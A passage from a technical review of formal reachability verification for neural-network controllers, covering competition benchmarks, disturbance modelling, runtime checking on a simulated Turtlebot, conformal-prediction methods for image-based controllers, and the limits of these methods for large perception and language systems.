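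Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the safety condition, a speed limit that rises with distance to the target and is nonlinear in the components of position and velocity. The box of starting states probably contributes too. At the corner nearest the target, the spacecraft can start at 0.396 metres per second where the limit is 0.403, so even a small over-approximation would cross the limit. JuliaReach verified the property under the same safety condition after its developers halved the range of starting velocities. CORA's computed sets grew explosively over the 40 seconds, although its simulations looked stable.

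The competition used the same twelve benchmarks in 2026 as in 2025 (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*). Some runs became faster, most notably in JuliaReach, where one proof for a double pendulum went from 40 minutes to 14. But Sasaki and colleagues report that the returning tools could settle essentially the same problems as before. The quadrotor, with twelve state variables, is still the highest-dimensional system for which any of them has proved a property. The only other twelve-variable benchmark is an airplane whose controller violates its specification, which a single bad trajectory is enough to show.

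## What remains when the model is inexact or the controller sees images?

The proofs described so far apply to the plant's equations. A flowpipe contains every state those equations allow, but a real machine can leave it if its motion differs from them.

Consider an uncontrolled plant with one variable and the equation x′ = x. If x starts at exactly 0, it stays there, so a perfect tool would compute a reachable set containing only 0. Now suppose the real machine follows x′ = x + w, where w is a constant push of 0.01 that nobody modelled. The machine leaves the computed set immediately, even though the proof about the model is correct. After t seconds the state is 0.01·(eᵗ − 1), which is 0.017 after one second and 1.47 after five.

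How much such an error matters depends on the plant. With x′ = −x + w, the same error would never move the state by more than 0.01, because the −x term pulls the state back towards zero.

### Adding the error to the model

The standard way to handle an inexact model is to include a disturbance w in the computation. The user specifies a range for w, for example −0.01 to 0.01, and the program computes a set that contains the resulting states for every w in that range. ReachNN already treats its own approximation error this way, as an unknown amount within a known bound. Sensor errors can be handled similarly, by widening the set of states that the network might read.

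For the uncontrolled plant, the set after five seconds then runs from −1.47 to 1.47. No better method could make it smaller, because a push of 0.01 in either direction takes the state that far.

Feedback can keep the true set small, but the tool still has to prove that it is small. Suppose that x′ = x + u + w and that the controller reads x every 0.2 seconds and outputs u = −2x. Starting from 0, the state stays within 0.01 of 0. But w is not a function of the starting state, so its effect goes into the remainder. As in the earlier toy system, the errors in x and u cannot cancel in the remainder, so the bound grows by a factor of about 1.66 at every control step and reaches ±1,130 after five seconds.

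If the disturbance is constant, the user can avoid this problem by declaring w as an extra state variable with the equation w′ = 0 and a starting range from −0.01 to 0.01. The polynomials then represent its effect on both x and u, and the errors cancel as they should. For the quadrotor, the extra variable would raise the maximum length of an order-4 polynomial from 210 terms to 330. A gusty wind is harder to handle, because each change in the wind would need its own variable.

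In either case, the plant's equations do not contain the bound on the disturbance w. An engineer has to get it by measuring the machine or arguing from physics, and the proof applies only while the real disturbance stays within that bound.

Huang's homepage lists a £162,000 project on "uncertainty-aware" reinforcement learning for autonomous driving, funded by the British research council EPSRC from July 2024 to July 2026. Its title suggests that the project is about training controllers to cope with uncertainty, which is a different task from bounding what a finished controller can do.

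In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and Wu (2026) estimate the bound from data for plants whose equations are unknown. They use conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a model's past errors to bound its next error with a chosen probability. This gives an interval for the unknown dynamics at each time step, and reachability analysis then checks whether the system stays safe within those intervals. They also train controllers to achieve a high reward while extending the horizon over which the guarantee holds. In seven test settings, including lane following and drone control, their controllers had the strongest provable guarantees of those compared.

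The engineer no longer has to guess a bound, but the guarantee becomes probabilistic, and the risk of error can add up across steps. If the interval for each step has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one of 25 intervals is wrong can be as high as 25%.

### Checking a robot while it drives

A robot can also limit the effect of model error by checking only a short time ahead and repeating the check from a new measurement of its state. In the unmodelled-push example, a two-second prediction would be off by at most 0.064, compared with 1.47 for a five-second one.

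Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Case Study*, tried this with POLAR-Express on a simulated Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot with a top speed of 0.22 metres per second. Huang is a co-author. The robot has to turn left in a walled area while avoiding obstacles that were absent when its network was trained. Every 0.2 seconds, POLAR-Express computes the set of positions the robot could reach over the next few steps under the network's control. If that set overlaps an obstacle, a backup controller steers the robot counterclockwise around it. POLAR-Express keeps analyzing the network while the backup is in control, and the network resumes control when its predicted set no longer overlaps an obstacle.

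The network takes the robot's two position coordinates and heading as inputs and outputs a forward speed and a turning speed. It has two hidden layers of 64 ReLU neurons, and Yang and colleagues trained it to imitate 100 expert trajectories. The robot carries a LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances, but the network never receives the scans. Separate software uses them to locate the robot and the obstacles.

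Yang and colleagues compared four prediction horizons. Dividing the time under the backup by its share of the run gives the length of the whole run:

| Steps predicted | Time under the backup | Share of the run | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.97 s | 27.0% | about 78 s |
| 15 | 22.37 s | 27.9% | about 80 s |
| 20 | 25.19 s | 30.6% | about 82 s |
| 30 | 28.99 s | 32.5% | about 89 s |

A longer horizon makes the robot react to obstacles sooner, but it also lets the over-approximation grow more, so the robot stops using the network when it might not need to.

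Longer predictions also take longer to compute. With 10 steps, POLAR-Express averaged less than 0.2 seconds per check as long as the Taylor models had degree 3 or lower, though individual checks could still have taken longer. With 15 steps, the reported run time is 0.26 seconds, apparently for a single check, which is too slow for a check every 0.2 seconds. With 30 steps, the robot checked less often. At top speed, the robot covers 4.4 centimetres in 0.2 seconds, so a late result matters little here, but a car on a motorway would travel about six metres in that time.

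Safety here depends on several assumptions. The plant model's three equations leave out wheel slip and inertia, so the robot moves exactly in the direction it faces and reaches any commanded speed instantly. The check starts from the estimated position as if it were exact, although starting from a small box around the estimate would allow for some error. The LiDAR also has to detect the obstacle and locate it correctly.

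Yang and colleagues' most important assumption is that the backup controller always gets the robot safely around the obstacle to a point where the network can take over. They acknowledge that the backup could enter states from which the network cannot recover. POLAR-Express does not analyze the backup, which controls the robot for 27% to 32% of the run, always when an obstacle may be near. A fuller guarantee would need a proof for the backup as well.

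The experiments took place only in simulation. Earlier, *Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2020) had compared verification results with the behaviour of a real one-tenth-scale racing car. Verification correlated strongly with safe driving in some cases, where the surroundings resembled the modelled environment.

Their network also received the raw LiDAR measurements, and the tools of the time could handle about 40 rays. The Turtlebot's scanner takes 360 measurements per turn, and even a small camera image has thousands of pixels.

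### Imitating a controller that sees images

POLAR fails at the first step of the loop when the controller works from images. It has to express the network's inputs as functions of the starting state, and no usable formula turns a cart's position into the pixels of a camera image.

Huang and four co-authors proposed a way around this. Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Dimensions*, replace the image-based controller with several small networks that read the state directly. They verify the small networks and then widen the computed sets to allow for the difference between the two kinds of controller. The procedure has five steps:

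1. They run the image-based controller from random starting states and record the states and actions. They then train small networks to reproduce the actions, each in its own part of the starting region. The training also lowers the networks' Lipschitz constants, as in the retraining of the cart-pendulum controller.
2. POLAR computes reachable sets for the small networks.
3. From each of 60 random starts in a subregion, they run the image-based controller and its imitator side by side and record the largest gap between them. They measure the gap either between the two trajectories or between the two controllers' actions.
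4. Conformal prediction turns the 60 gaps into an error bound. A bound on trajectories widens the finished reachable sets. A bound on actions widens the remainder of the network's output at every control step, and the plant's equations carry the extra width forward.
5. Where the gap is too large, they split the region and train new imitators. Where the gap is acceptable but the reachable sets are too wide, they train for a smaller Lipschitz constant.

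For the statistical argument in step 4, suppose someone draws a 61st start in the same way as the other 60. When all 61 gaps are sorted by size, the new one is equally likely to be in any position. The chance that it is no larger than the 58th smallest of the original 60 is therefore at least 58/61, or just over 95%. The only requirement on the controller is that someone can run it, so its size and architecture do not matter.

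Geng and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks, which were an inverted pendulum, a car that has to get up a hill (the mountain car), and a cart that balances a pole (the cart-pole). They divided the starting region into small cells and ran ten simulations from each. If all ten reached the goal, they counted the cell as truly safe. The table shows how many of the truly safe cells each method verified, with four imitators for the pendulum and the cart-pole and ten for the mountain car. For comparison, they applied conformal prediction directly to the image-based controller, without reachability analysis.

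| Task | Conformal prediction alone | Widened by trajectory gap | Widened by action gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 65.6% | 79.4% | 40.5% |
| Mountain car | 46.9% | 72.1% | 26.6% |
| Cart-pole | 67.0% | 74.5% | 72.4% |

Reachability analysis with trajectory-based widening verified more of the safe cells than pure statistics did on all three tasks. The action-based version did so only on the cart-pole and was much worse on the other two tasks, probably because the controller's feedback can correct a wrong action in a real run, while the computed sets keep the full error from every step.

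This method's design also allows a "safe" verdict to be wrong. On the mountain car, 2.1% of the cells that the trajectory-based version declared safe contained a starting state from which the simulated car failed. The true figure may be higher, because ten successful runs do not prove that a cell is safe.

### What the 95% refers to

POLAR's ordinary theorem covers every start in the initial set. With conformal prediction, the guarantee is that the trajectory from a randomly drawn start stays inside the widened sets with a probability of at least 95%. The new start has to come from the same distribution as the sampled ones, which Geng and colleagues chose to be uniform. The camera also has to behave as it did during sampling, so if the calibration runs took place in daylight, the 95% guarantee does not apply at dusk.

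Geng and colleagues state their theorem more strongly, saying that the widened sets contain the trajectories from *all* starts in the region with a probability of at least 95%. This does not follow from their error bound, which is defined for a single random start. Suppose glare sends the system far off course from 1% of the starts in a region. A sample of 60 starts has about a 98% chance of containing at most two of these bad starts, and the bound ignores the two largest gaps. The widened sets would therefore nearly always omit some reachable states.

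The experiments support only the weaker reading. The trajectory-based version produced some wrong "safe" verdicts on both the pendulum and the mountain car, which could not happen if every verified cell lay within the truly safe set. In evaluating these results, Geng and colleagues treat 95% as the minimum share of "safe" verdicts that should be correct.

Even for random starts, the 95% coverage is an average over possible samples. With 60 runs, about 5% of samples give a bound that covers less than 90% of new starts. The pendulum task has 64 subregions with a separate sample in each, so about three of them can be expected to have bounds below 90%. More runs per region would make such bounds less common.

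Geng and colleagues acknowledge that sampling "downgrades the exhaustive guarantees of formal verification". They also added random noise to the state before generating the image, so that the image no longer matched the state exactly. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 in the angle and its rate of change, the share of safe pendulum cells that the trajectory-based version verified fell from 79% to 53%. None of its "safe" verdicts for the pendulum was wrong in that test.

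### Replacing the camera

Two of the same researchers, Yuang Geng and Ivan Ruchkin, later tried a different approach without Huang. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) keeps the image-based controller but replaces the camera with a network trained to turn the physical state into an image of 96 by 96 pixels. This network, the controller and the plant's equations form a loop in which every part is a known function, so a verifier can compute reachable sets for it.

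The training gives more weight to pixels that affect the controller's action, so the artificial images do not have to match the real ones everywhere. It also penalizes artificial images that lead the controller to a different action than the real images would. In tests from 20 starting states, the trajectories with the artificial camera differed from those with the original by an average of 0.07% to 0.8% of the state range on three simple control tasks, and by 4.45% on a braking task in a driving simulator.

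To tighten the bounds, the method cuts the starting region into cells and adaptively chooses which ones to split further. After 800 seconds, it had settled about 92% of the starting region for a cart-pole with four variables, but only 44% for the braking task. These proofs cover 20 control steps, which is 0.4 seconds for the cart-pole and two seconds for the car. On average, the artificial camera and the controller together caused between 67% and 78% of the excess width in the bounds, and the plant's equations caused the rest.

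For the cells it settles, this method restores the "every start" guarantee, but only for the loop with the artificial camera. *Bridging Dimensions*, by contrast, makes a statistical claim about the original image-based system. Geng, Li and colleagues state that their certificates do not hold for the real system, and they suggest statistically bounding the difference between the real loop and the artificial one. That would bring back the assumptions of conformal prediction.

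The artificial camera used by Geng, Li and colleagues also produces exactly one image for each state, whereas a real camera can produce many, depending on the light or the background. Adding random inputs would let one state lead to different images, but they deliberately left these out because the inputs have no physical meaning and a verifier has to allow for their whole range. When they tested an artificial camera with random inputs, the bounds on how safely the system met its specification were between 1.9 and 69 times as wide. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) includes random inputs. Its procedure first searches for failures by simulating many combinations of states and random inputs, and rechecks any failing run in higher-precision arithmetic. It then tries to prove the remaining cases with reachability analysis.

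### Large perception and language systems

Several premises of the POLAR theorem fail at once for larger learned systems, including the premise that the input consists of a few physical quantities. If a tool treated each pixel of a 96-by-96 image as a separate variable, a polynomial of order 2 could have more than 42 million terms. The tool would also have to cover every combination of pixel values in the given ranges, including images that no camera would produce. *Bridging Dimensions*, which Huang co-wrote, states that existing verification tools do not scale to inputs with thousands of dimensions.

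A language model's architecture is another obstacle. A 2024 guide to POLAR-Express, by the same five people as the Turtlebot study, describes a tool for feed-forward networks with continuous activation functions, tested on controllers with two or three hidden layers of 16 to 100 neurons. A language model generates text one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Taylor models could in principle enclose the smooth calculations inside such a model, but the choice of token is discontinuous. An arbitrarily small change in the scores can select a different token and change the rest of the text. An enclosure would have to cover every token that might be chosen, and the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length.

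A proof also needs a precise description of what must not happen. For the Turtlebot, "unsafe" is a region on a map. *Bridging Dimensions* defines its goals in physical variables such as position and angle, even though the controller works from images. A robot that follows spoken instructions could still have forbidden regions, and a proof that its arm never enters them would be meaningful. But no one has defined a set of states that corresponds to "misleads the user" or "misunderstands the request", and there are no differential equations for how a person responds.

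The imitation method could in principle extend to a large controller, because its statistical step only requires running the controller. It would still need a plant with known equations and few variables, and small networks that reproduce the controller's actions from the physical state alone. Such networks cannot reproduce a controller that also responds to instructions unless the instruction is fixed in advance.

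Huang and his co-authors do not claim to cover such systems. The 2024 guide lists scaling to high-dimensional systems as an open challenge, and *Bridging Dimensions* claims only a statistical guarantee for image-based controllers on three small benchmarks.
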